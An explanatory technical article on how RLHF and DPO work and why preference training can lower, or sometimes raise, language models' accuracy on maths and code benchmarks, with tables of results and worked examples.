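# Why preference training can lower accuracy on tasks with one correct answer

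## How preference training works and what a checkable task is

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. People or another model make these judgements, and the training then makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Developers apply it after the model has learned from a large body of text, and usually after training on example responses. This step accounts for much of the difference between a raw text predictor and a usable chat assistant.

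Preference training suits requests where quality is a matter of judgement. Developers also apply it to models that have to do arithmetic, solve competition problems and write programs, where a response is right or wrong regardless of what a reader thinks of it. Results on these tasks are mixed. A model can score higher on chat benchmarks while its accuracy in maths or code stays flat or falls.

### Tokens, probabilities and example responses

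A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax converts those scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write as

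$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_k$ its $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ everything before that token. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model itself, which this literature often calls the policy. Long products of small numbers are awkward, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

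$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k}).$$

A log-probability of zero means certainty, and any probability below certainty has a negative log. A text can have a low probability even when each of its tokens is highly predictable. For example, if each token in a 100-token text has probability 0.9, the whole text has a log-probability of about −10.5, which is a probability of roughly one in 38,000.

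Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to raise the probability of given example responses. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative of the log-probabilities above, summed or averaged over the training tokens. Somebody must write or select a good response for every prompt, and the loss includes no bad responses. Raising the probability of the example response lowers the combined probability of all other responses by the same amount.

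### From comparisons to a reward

It is often easier to collect relative judgements of quality than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note. Plenty of people who could not write a good summary can choose between two. The usual bridge from such choices to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

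$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is three points higher has a 95% chance.

The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists two assumptions of the model that real judgements break: that only the difference in reward matters, and that preferences follow a consistent order. The second fails when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because a different attribute decides each comparison. The reward is whatever number best accounts for the labels, and the formula doesn't specify what that number represents.

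Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley–Terry model in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Write $y^+$ for the chosen response, the one marked better, and $y^-$ for the rejected response. The reward model learns by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\big),$$

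averaged over the training pairs, where $\phi$ stands for its parameters. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

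The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the SFT model. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference, and the coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, so its scores become unreliable when the language model moves too far from the reference. Without the penalty, the language model may also collapse onto a single high-scoring response.

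### Direct preference optimization

RLHF requires several models and constant sampling. Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective, on paper, with one loss and a fixed set of pairs. The derivation starts from the known solution of the penalised objective. The best possible model is the reference model with every response reweighted by its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big).$$

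The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and nobody can compute it in practice, because it runs over every possible response. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is identical for both, so it cancels. What remains is a preference model written entirely in the language model's own probabilities. Putting the model under training in the place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

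$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each log-ratio measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. The margin, $m$, is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's. It measures how much the gap between their log-probabilities has changed relative to the reference model. The loss for a single pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 20 lowers the loss to 0.13.

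The gradient gives the direction in which each training step moves the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta m)\,\nabla_\theta m\big].$$

Training steps go against the gradient, which cancels the minus sign in front. The reference model is frozen, so $\nabla_\theta m$ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected response's. Adding the chosen response's gradient raises its probability, as SFT would, and subtracting the rejected response's gradient lowers the probability of that response. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ sets the size of the step. It is one half at the start, close to one for a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order, and close to zero once the margin is wide, so pairs already in order contribute almost nothing. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate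 without this factor.

The loss depends on the two log-probabilities only through the margin. If the chosen response gains 5 units of log-probability and the rejected one loses 5, the margin is 10. The margin is also 10 if the chosen response stays where it was and the rejected one loses 10, so the loss is the same in both cases. More generally, adding the same number to both log-probabilities doesn't change the loss. Razin and colleagues show that a family of related losses has this form, which allows likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of chosen responses while the preference loss improves.

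DPO also differs from RLHF in where its training responses come from. Responses are on-policy when the model being trained generates them, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere, such as a public dataset written by other models. RLHF samples new responses from the model throughout training. The DPO recipe starts with pairs sampled from the reference model, which are on-policy at the first step and slightly less so at each later step. In practice, many developers reuse public pairs instead. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the chosen responses, so that the reference model more closely resembles the source of the data.

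In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, part of his online textbook, Lambert names this reliance on other models' text as a leading explanation for why DPO tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons. Developers still use DPO widely, including for Llama 3 Instruct, because it is much simpler to run. Variants that generate and label new responses during training partly close the gap.

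### Answers and solutions

A task is checkable if a fixed procedure, called a verifier, can mark its final result right or wrong, for example by matching a number or running tests. A judge is a person or model that compares responses.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. One GSM8K problem shows what a verifier does and does not check. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person eat?

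- Four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen. 8 × 12 = 96, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6.
- Two dozen is 24. Four batches of 24 make 96, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6.
- Four batches of a dozen make 48, and 48 ÷ 16 = 3.

The answer is the final result, here 6. A solution is the whole text that leads to it. The list has two correct solutions with one answer between them, and one wrong solution that slips by reading "two dozen" as one. Many more correct solutions exist, since any change of wording or order makes a new string. The probability that a model gives the answer $a$ is the sum over all of them:

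$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_{y\,\text{ending in}\,a}\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

A training pair touches one correct string directly. The test score depends on the sum.

The verifier sees only the 6. A pupil who wrote "4 + 2 = 6" would get full marks. Cobbe and colleagues met the same problem when they labelled model-written solutions by their final answers: some reached the right number through flawed reasoning. (They used the word "verifier" for a network trained on those labels to estimate whether a solution is correct, which is a different thing from the fixed check that produced the labels.)

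For programs, the final result to check is what the program does when run. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argue against comparing a generated program with a reference text, because a vast number of different programs do the same job. They found that programs that failed often resembled the reference more closely than programs that worked. Unit tests avoid this problem, but tests that cover too little let faulty programs through.

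A condolence letter to a colleague whose father has died has no final result to extract and compare with a correct answer. One letter may be warmer and another more restrained, and most readers might agree on their preference, but the only way to evaluate the letters is for a judge to decide which is better.

Preference pairs also come in two kinds. In chat preference pairs, people or a model have ranked two responses for general quality, and the task can be anything from writing a condolence letter to solving a calculus problem. In correctness pairs, the chosen solution reaches the right answer and the rejected one does not, like the first and third cookie solutions. DPO can train on either kind with the same loss. A verifier can also supply a reward directly, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

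### What the main tests measure

Four of the tests that recur in this research use a verifier:

- GSM8K has 8,500 grade-school word problems of two to eight steps, marked on the final number.
- MATH, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, has 12,500 high-school competition problems, marked by exact match after a clean-up that treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer.
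- AIME is a three-hour American school competition of 15 questions from the Mathematical Association of America, or MAA, with every answer a whole number from 0 to 999.
- LiveCodeBench, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, has programming contest problems with release dates, and a program counts only if it passes all the hidden tests.

Two others use a judge:

- Arena-Hard, from Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, has 500 difficult prompts from real users, and a judge model compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model.
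- WildBench, from Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, has 1,024 real user tasks, and a judge model works through a checklist for each.

Tests on the same subject can belong to different groups. Lin and colleagues count more than 57% of Arena-Hard as coding and debugging, yet a judge model scores the programs by reading them, and they don't have to pass any tests. Jain and colleagues left out contest problems that accept several correct answers, because comparing outputs cannot grade them. A single request can also mix the two kinds of grading. One WildBench task asks for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit. A program could check the length, but the checklist also includes a question on whether the language is beautiful.

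Judge-based scores are closely related to preference training. On Arena-Hard, the judge drafts its own solution, sees each pair of responses in both orders and grades on a five-point scale. Li and colleagues then turn the comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies the reward model and DPO. They validate the scores against human votes, reporting a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings. Success is therefore measured by agreement with preferences, as it is in training. The scores can also reflect judges' known weaknesses, such as a preference for longer responses. WildBench has an optional correction for this, which changes a slight win to a tie if the winning response is longer by more than a set number of characters.

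The maths tests have become less useful for comparing the strongest models. Vals AI stopped running the AIME exam on new models in 2026, when the top score on its *AIME* leaderboard was 98%. The exam still separates weaker models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which scored 16%. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), a ready-made version for testing models, has only 30 problems. Each is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the score from a single run cannot change by two points. Vals AI averaged eight runs over two years' exams for this reason.

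### One attempt or several

Single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, is the share of problems that a model gets right with one response each. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ responses is right. Estimating it from exactly $k$ responses is noisy, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number $n$ for each problem, count the $c$ correct ones and compute the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

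$$\mathrm{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

With 2 correct responses out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. Papers such as *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still use the pass@k formula, which reduces to the share of correct attempts when $k=1$.

The two numbers can differ widely. Codex, the OpenAI programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. For many of the problems it could solve, only a small share of its samples were correct. A user who receives a single completion benefits from the other ninety-nine only if something, such as a set of tests, picks out a correct one.

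Accuracy on one attempt and success within many attempts can also move in opposite directions. Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model on GSM8K solutions for many passes through the data, using only SFT. Accuracy on one attempt kept rising slowly, but success within 100 attempts peaked in the first few passes and then fell, as the model became overconfident and its samples covered fewer of the possible ways to reach an answer.

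## How much accuracy is lost, and when none is

The complaint that preference training hurts maths and code covers two different claims. The first is that training a model to write responses that people or a judge like makes it worse at problems it used to solve. The second is that accuracy stays flat or falls even when developers train on correctness pairs, which label the same distinction that the test measures. Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the other. Chat preference labels aren't specifically about correctness, so a drop after chat training could simply mean that general quality is a poor proxy for it. That explanation doesn't fit correctness pairs, where the labels favour correct answers and a drop most likely comes from how training uses them.

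The complaint about chat preferences is the older one. OpenAI's researchers were already writing about an "alignment tax" in 2022, after RLHF had made their instruction-following models somewhat less accurate on public tests.

### One model under six judges

The most informative recent experiment on chat preferences varied only the judge. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba with strong maths scores, on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous responses. A different model had already written a reference response to each prompt. A judge model compared Qwen3-8B's response with the reference, and the reward was +1 if the judge chose Qwen3-8B's response and −1 otherwise. Responses much longer than the reference got −1 regardless of the judge's choice. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning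 algorithm, then adjusted Qwen3-8B towards higher rewards. No verifier checked Qwen3-8B's answers.

With GenRM-RLVR-8B as the judge, the model's score on Arena-Hard v2, a newer version of the chat benchmark, rose from 26.5 to 53.1. Its accuracy fell from 67.6% to 58.3% on AIME 2025 and from 50.8% to 47.4% on LiveCodeBench.

In the judge's name, "GenRM" stands for generative reward model, a judge that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. "RLVR" describes how Lai and colleagues trained the judge, rather than Qwen3-8B, the model whose maths got worse. They rewarded the judge whenever its verdict matched a preference dataset's label for which of two responses was better. Qwen3-8B never received a reward for correctness as such.

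They repeated the experiment with five other judges. Two were Qwen3 models with no extra training as judges. Two others, with "R-Align" in their names, were rewarded in training only when their verdict was right and their reasons matched a reference explanation. GPQA, in the table below, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Judge | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard v2 |
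|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B before training) | 77.6 | 67.6 | 60.9 | 50.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.7 | 64.8 | 59.7 | 48.8 | 46.6 |
| GenRM-RLVR-8B | 73.7 | 58.3 | 58.7 | 47.4 | 53.1 |
| GenRM-R-Align-8B | 75.4 | 64.2 | 59.0 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1 | 64.1 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 51.0 |
| GenRM-RLVR-14B | 75.5 | 64.8 | 57.1 | 50.1 | 55.9 |
| GenRM-R-Align-14B | 76.5 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 49.4 | 60.2 |

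(The paper's prose gives 75.4 as the LiveCodeBench score under GenRM-R-Align-8B. That is the AIME 2024 score, and the LiveCodeBench score is 51.5.)

Accuracy fell from the starting model's level in 22 of 24 comparisons, which covered four checkable tests and six judges. Most of the falls were small. Averaged over the six judges, accuracy fell by 3.7 points on AIME 2025, just under two on both AIME 2024 and GPQA, and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench. Scores on Arena-Hard v2 rose by 20 to 34 points.

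These 24 comparisons are not fully independent, because all six on a given test share one starting score. If Qwen3-8B's baseline score was too high by chance, every later model would seem to have lost accuracy. As an outside check for AIME, the Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, measured Qwen3-8B at 76.0% on AIME 2024 and 67.3% on AIME 2025. The six trained models average 75.8% on AIME 2024, which is almost no loss from the Qwen figure, and three of them score above it. On AIME 2025, all six score below the Qwen figure, though one is below it by only 0.1 points. This check is rough because the two groups may have used different settings, but it suggests some reason to doubt the losses in the AIME 2024 column.

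The table also shows that a larger gain in chat doesn't necessarily come with a larger loss in maths. Training with GenRM-R-Align-14B as the judge produced the largest gain on Arena-Hard v2 and the smallest loss on AIME 2025, 0.4 points, while GenRM-RLVR-8B produced a smaller chat gain and a loss of 9.3 points. The prompts, algorithm and settings were the same for every judge, so the loss evidently depends on the judge and not just on further training on chat prompts. Good judges differ from bad ones in their reasons for preferring a response. A seventh judge, the existing model RRM-32B, did much worse than the others. The average score across general, science, code and instruction-following tests collapsed during training while the reward kept rising.

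### Which stage cost Qwen3-32B its points

Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family, offers evidence from a commercial training process. The Qwen Team published its scores after each of three successive stages. The earliest of these is reinforcement learning on maths and code, with rewards from fixed rules. Next comes an SFT stage that teaches the model to answer either after long reasoning ("thinking mode") or directly, at the user's choice. The last stage, general RL, covers more than 20 kinds of task, from following formatting instructions to using software tools. These are the scores in thinking mode:

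| Test | After reasoning RL | After SFT | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

From the left column to the right, AIME 2024 drops by 2.4 points and LiveCodeBench by 2.7, while Arena-Hard rises by 7. Not all of the drop comes from preference training, because the SFT stage in between uses no preference comparisons. SFT accounts for 1.9 of the 2.4 points on AIME and 1.2 of the 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. General RL accounts for the remaining 0.5 and 1.5.

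The half-point difference on AIME is indistinguishable from zero. The Qwen Team averaged 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, which is careful by the standards of this literature, but random variation between attempts alone still gives a score near 82% a standard error of up to 0.9 points.

General RL is also only partly preference training. Its rewards come from fixed rules, a model that grades responses against a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. Only the last is preference training in the sense used here, and the published scores don't separate its effect. So the Qwen3-32B results support a modest version of the claim about chat preferences. A stage that includes them lowered code scores by about a point and a half and perhaps didn't lower maths scores at all.

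With reasoning turned off, the same stage raised scores from 28.5% to 31.0% on AIME 2024 and from 50.4% to 54.6% on GPQA, while LiveCodeBench barely changed, from 31.1% to 31.3%. These results are evidence against a general loss of mathematical knowledge. General RL seems instead to have disturbed how the model handles long solutions to hard problems. The Qwen Team conjectures that training on a broader range of tasks compromised the model's specialized abilities on complex problems, and they accepted this loss in exchange for versatility.

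### Cases where accuracy rose

By contrast, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Super, a 49-billion-parameter model built from Meta's Llama, improved on maths, science and coding tests after preference training. Its developers ran two rounds of RLHF on general-purpose prompts, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to score the responses. Neither the prompts nor the reward model targeted maths or code. The model's Arena-Hard score rose from 69.1 to 88.1, and its scores rose on every other benchmark they used except IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The developers speculate that RLHF helped the model make better use of knowledge it already had.

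This training was the same kind as in *R-Align*, with responses sampled from the model and a reward for general quality, but it had the opposite outcome. The gain from RLHF alone is harder to determine because Nvidia's main results compare the SFT model with the finished one, and between them the developers also ran reinforcement learning on instruction-following and merged checkpoints to balance competing goals. From the SFT model to the finished one, scores with reasoning on rose from 50% to 60% on AIME 2025 and from 40.9% to 45.5% on LiveCodeBench. With reasoning off, the score on MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, fell from 76.8% to 74.0%.

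Results for Nano, the smallest model in the family, are more mixed. It went through two rounds of preference training on fixed sets of its own responses, mainly to improve its control over reasoning and its instruction-following. With reasoning on, its IFEval score rose by about nine points and its MATH500 score by one. Its AIME 2025 score fell from 51.6% to 47.1%, but Nvidia tested this model on only half the exam, or 15 problems, so the drop equals about two-thirds of a problem.

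The Allen Institute for AI used DPO to improve reasoning. Its technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models that includes Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering. To build preference pairs, the developers had a strong model, Qwen3 32B, write the chosen response to each prompt and a very weak one, Qwen3 0.6B, write the rejected response, so no one had to compare responses. They call this delta learning because the useful signal is supposed to be in the difference between the two.

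On a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO on these pairs had the following effects:

| Test | SFT model | More SFT on the chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| GPQA | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| IFEval | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |

The middle column shows that the model got worse on every test when it was trained simply to imitate the chosen responses, probably because it had already learned from better examples in its earlier SFT. The same responses helped once the model had weaker ones to contrast them with, so the gain did not come from copying a stronger model's solutions.

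In a second comparison, which started from another 7B checkpoint, DPO raised the AIME 2025 score from 57.6% to 62.7% and the LiveCodeBench score from 67.8% to 75.1%. The developers evaluated each model in this comparison only once, but the gains were roughly the same size as in the first. DPO also improved pass@k on AIME, so it did more than make existing successes more frequent.

These preference pairs are unusual, however, because the label records only which model wrote the response. Qwen3 32B is right far more often than Qwen3 0.6B, scoring 71.0% on AIME 2025 against 15.2%. For a maths prompt, the chosen response is therefore much more likely to be correct, even though nobody checked it. The result shows that DPO can improve reasoning, but it shows less about what happens when a judge ranks responses for general quality. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests a checkable skill, still fell by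 4.5 points. In the second comparison it fell by 2 points, but RLVR then raised it from 75.9% to 82.3%, more than making up the loss.

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, used preferences closer to those of ordinary chat. They sampled responses from several models, ranked them with a general reward model and ran DPO with a likelihood anchor, a term that keeps the chosen response from losing probability. The average over six maths tests rose from 32.0% to 46.5% for a 7B Olmo model and from 39.0% to 52.8% for a 32B one. Here imitation explains a good part of the gain, since SFT on the highly ranked responses alone gave the 7B model more than half of its improvement, raising its average to 40.4%.

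A model's starting point probably matters a great deal. Leng and colleagues began with instruction-tuned models that scored under 8% on AIME 2025 in one case and 8.1% in the other, and almost any exposure to good solutions could help them. Qwen3-8B began at 67.6%, after its developers had trained it intensively for reasoning, so it had more accuracy to lose. But Olmo 3 Think and Llama-Nemotron Super were also reasoning models, with scores of 50% or more, and they gained. Training on chat preferences can lower a strong reasoning model's maths and code scores by a few points, but it doesn't do so reliably, and the same broad method has also produced gains.

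### Training on correct and incorrect solutions

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Full-Step-DPO* that DPO often didn't work well even with correctness pairs, which remove the doubt about whether the labels reward the right thing. The paper mainly presents a method that weights the individual steps of a solution, and plain DPO on whole solutions is one of the baselines. They tested plain DPO on four models with seven or eight billion parameters, each already fine-tuned on maths solutions. The training problems derive from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. GK2023 is a set of 385 problems from the Chinese university entrance exam, and OCW has 272 university-level science problems.

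| Starting model | MATH | GSM8K | GK2023 | OCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 → 24.8 | 77.7 → 70.7 | 15.8 → 15.8 | 10.7 → 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 → 23.4 | 78.5 → 62.3 | 20.5 → 11.7 | 12.5 → 9.9 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 → 51.7 | 86.4 → 87.3 | 30.4 → 31.2 | 19.1 → 18.4 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 → 20.0 | 88.3 → 27.3 | 33.0 → 8.8 | 15.8 → 8.1 |

Llama-3-8B-SFT lost 16 points on GSM8K and more than a quarter of its accuracy on MATH, so Xu and colleagues understate the weaker models' losses when they call them slight. Only DeepSeekMath lost no accuracy. Its gain of 0.9 points on GSM8K is about 12 problems out of 1,319, which could easily be chance.

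Qwen2-7B-SFT started as the best of the four models on both main tests and ended as the worst. Its accuracy on grade-school word problems fell 61 points, from about 88% to 27.3%. On MATH it fell 33.9 points, which the paper misprints as 23.9. Such a large drop on easy arithmetic looks more like a breakdown in the model's output than a gradual loss of skill. Training can evidently go badly wrong even when every label is correct.

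These are large effects on large test sets, so sampling error can't explain them, but they may not generalize. Plain DPO is the baseline that the paper's own method is meant to beat. Researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, and DPO is sensitive to its settings. The damage also depends on the model, since DeepSeekMath was unharmed on problems from the same source.

Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) got a better result from plain DPO in *Forward versus Backward*. They sampled up to five solutions from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of 2,000 GSM8K problems to find a correct one and an incorrect one. DPO on these pairs raised GSM8K accuracy from 83.1% to 86.6%.

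Their training was much gentler. It used low-rank adaptation, which changed only a set of added parameters equal to 0.25% of the model, and it ran for about 119 steps. Xu and colleagues' recipe makes 16 pairs per problem from roughly 10,000 prompts, which comes to about 2,500 steps. If they trained the plain DPO baseline on the same amount of data, it ran for about twenty times as many steps, during which its accuracy could fall. That may explain the difference, but it is a guess, because nobody has run the two recipes on the same model.

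The gain is uncertain. Nikazad and Ramanujan tested 350 problems and sampled one solution for each, so the 3.5-point gain amounts to 12 more problems solved. Each of the two accuracies has a standard error of about two points.

They also asked the model to judge each of its own solutions as pass or fail. Before training, it flagged 67.8% of its wrong answers. After DPO on correct and incorrect solutions, it flagged only 44.7%. They expected that training a separate model on pairs of right and wrong verdicts would make it better at catching errors, but it flagged only 46.3%. They conclude that preference optimization made the models more confident in their outputs.

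The percentages translate into small counts, which give a fuller picture:

| | Before DPO | After DPO on solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tested | 350 | 350 |
| Wrong answers | 59 | 47 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 40 | 21 |
| Wrong answers not flagged | 19 | 26 |
| Correct answers wrongly flagged | 39 | 31 |

After DPO, the model made fewer mistakes, but the number it failed to flag when checking its own answers rose from 19 to 26. The share of correct verdicts hardly changed, at 83.4% before training and 83.7% after. DPO seems to have made the model more likely to judge an answer correct, with little effect on its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Some of the increase may also have occurred because the remaining mistakes were harder to spot, as they would be if training removed mostly careless slips.

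Reported results from training on correctness pairs range from a modest gain in accuracy to a collapse. Plain DPO can improve accuracy with these pairs, but correct labels don't guarantee that it will.

### What can pass for lost ability

A model's score can fall after training even if the model hasn't become worse at maths. The simplest explanation is a change in answer format. A verifier has to locate the final answer before checking it, and a model that has learned to write in a friendlier style may put the answer in a different place, or write "six cookies each" where the verifier requires a bare number.

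*Olmo 3* describes an extreme case from an earlier training stage that didn't involve preferences. The Allen Institute's developers added chat data in which special markers, new to the model, separated the user's turns from the assistant's. The model began to write these markers in its own output, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to zero. With the same layout but ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.0%. The developers attribute most of the drop to the program that extracts answers, so the zero doesn't show that the model had forgotten arithmetic.

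Response length can have almost as large an effect. After its final training stage, Qwen3-32B gets 81.4% on AIME 2024 with reasoning on and 31.0% with it off. The parameters are the same in both modes, so the 50-point gap comes entirely from how much the model writes before it answers. Preference training can unintentionally change that length. For example, the length penalty in *R-Align* applied only to the visible response, so the reasoning before it could grow or shrink. If the reasoning shrank, accuracy on hard problems could fall even though the model could still solve them with longer reasoning.

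Every test limits output length, and a solution that reaches the limit before stating an answer counts as wrong. A model that has become more thorough, and so writes longer solutions, could therefore look less accurate under a tight limit. The Qwen Team allowed 38,912 tokens on AIME for this reason, more than on their other tests.

Small tests make all of this harder to see. If a model answers $n$ problems once each and gets a share $p$ of them right, the standard error of its accuracy is

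$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 8.9 percentage points for a model that gets 60% on 30 AIME problems, 1.1 points for one that gets 80% on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, and 0.7 points for one that gets half of the 5,000 MATH test problems right. Repeated attempts at each problem reduce the part of this error that comes from randomness in the model's answers, but not the part that arises because a particular year's exam may happen to suit one model better than another. The 9.3-point drop on AIME 2025 in *R-Align*, the largest in that experiment, equals just under three problems.

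The order of the data and other random choices in training also affect the resulting model, and most of the comparisons above rest on one training run for each method. At a stage well before any preference training, Olmo 3's developers trained a 32B model twice with different random seeds, and the two versions differed by 1.3 points on a group of maths tests. Many of the reported effects of chat preferences are about that size.

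Results also depend on which checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, researchers choose to report. Leng and colleagues tested theirs on maths every 100 steps, then reported either the checkpoint with the best maths score or the last one, whichever did better. Nvidia's developers also selected checkpoints using a subset of their reasoning tests. Selecting checkpoints this way favours high maths scores and can hide a decline that begins late in training, although it is sensible if the aim is to release a good model.

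Selecting for maths also doesn't prevent other skills from getting worse. In the *GroupDPO* experiment, the 32B model improved by nearly 14 points in maths, but its score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles with a single correct solution, fell from 30.0% to 19.1%. The 7B model, trained in much the same way, rose from 17.5% to 25.4% on the same puzzles. Such a sharp drop, against the trend of the other tests and in only one of two similar models, is a reason to check whether the 32B model's solutions were wrong, unfinished, or correct but in a form that the grader couldn't read.

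## A preferred answer need not be a correct one

When a loss of accuracy is real, one possible cause is that the labels reward something other than correctness. If judges respond to style as well as correctness, training makes a model do more of whatever judges respond to, and the response with the better style is wrong on some problems, then accuracy can fall even when the optimiser finds the exact optimum of the training objective.

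This cause applies to training on chat preferences but not, in this simple form, to correctness pairs.

### A judge that gives points for polish

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 0.8 for a correct answer and adds 1.0 for polish, such as a clear layout and a confident tone. On a maths problem, a plain solution with the right answer gets 0.8, while a polished solution with a wrong answer gets 1.0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge prefers the polished wrong solution with probability $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a few dozen verdicts.

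Training turns this slight preference into a strong one. Let the reference model give the right solution with probability 0.60 and the wrong one with probability 0.40, and let the penalty weight $\beta$ be 0.1. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the right solution has probability

$$\pi^*(\text{right})=\frac{0.60\,e^{0.8/0.1}}{0.60\,e^{0.8/0.1}+0.40\,e^{1.0/0.1}}\approx 0.17.$$

Dividing the rewards by 0.1 turns their difference of 0.2 into 2, which multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong solution by $e^2$, about 7.4. Accuracy on this problem therefore falls from 60% to 17%. DPO has the same optimum in theory.

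How far accuracy falls depends on the penalty $\beta$ and on how often the reference model gives the right solution. With $\beta=1$, the probability of the right solution is 0.55, and with $\beta=0.05$ it drops to 0.03. If the reference model had given the right solution with probability 0.99, the trained model would still give it with probability 0.93 at $\beta=0.1$. A biased judge therefore lowers accuracy most on problems that the reference model gets right only some of the time.

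### How much judges care about style

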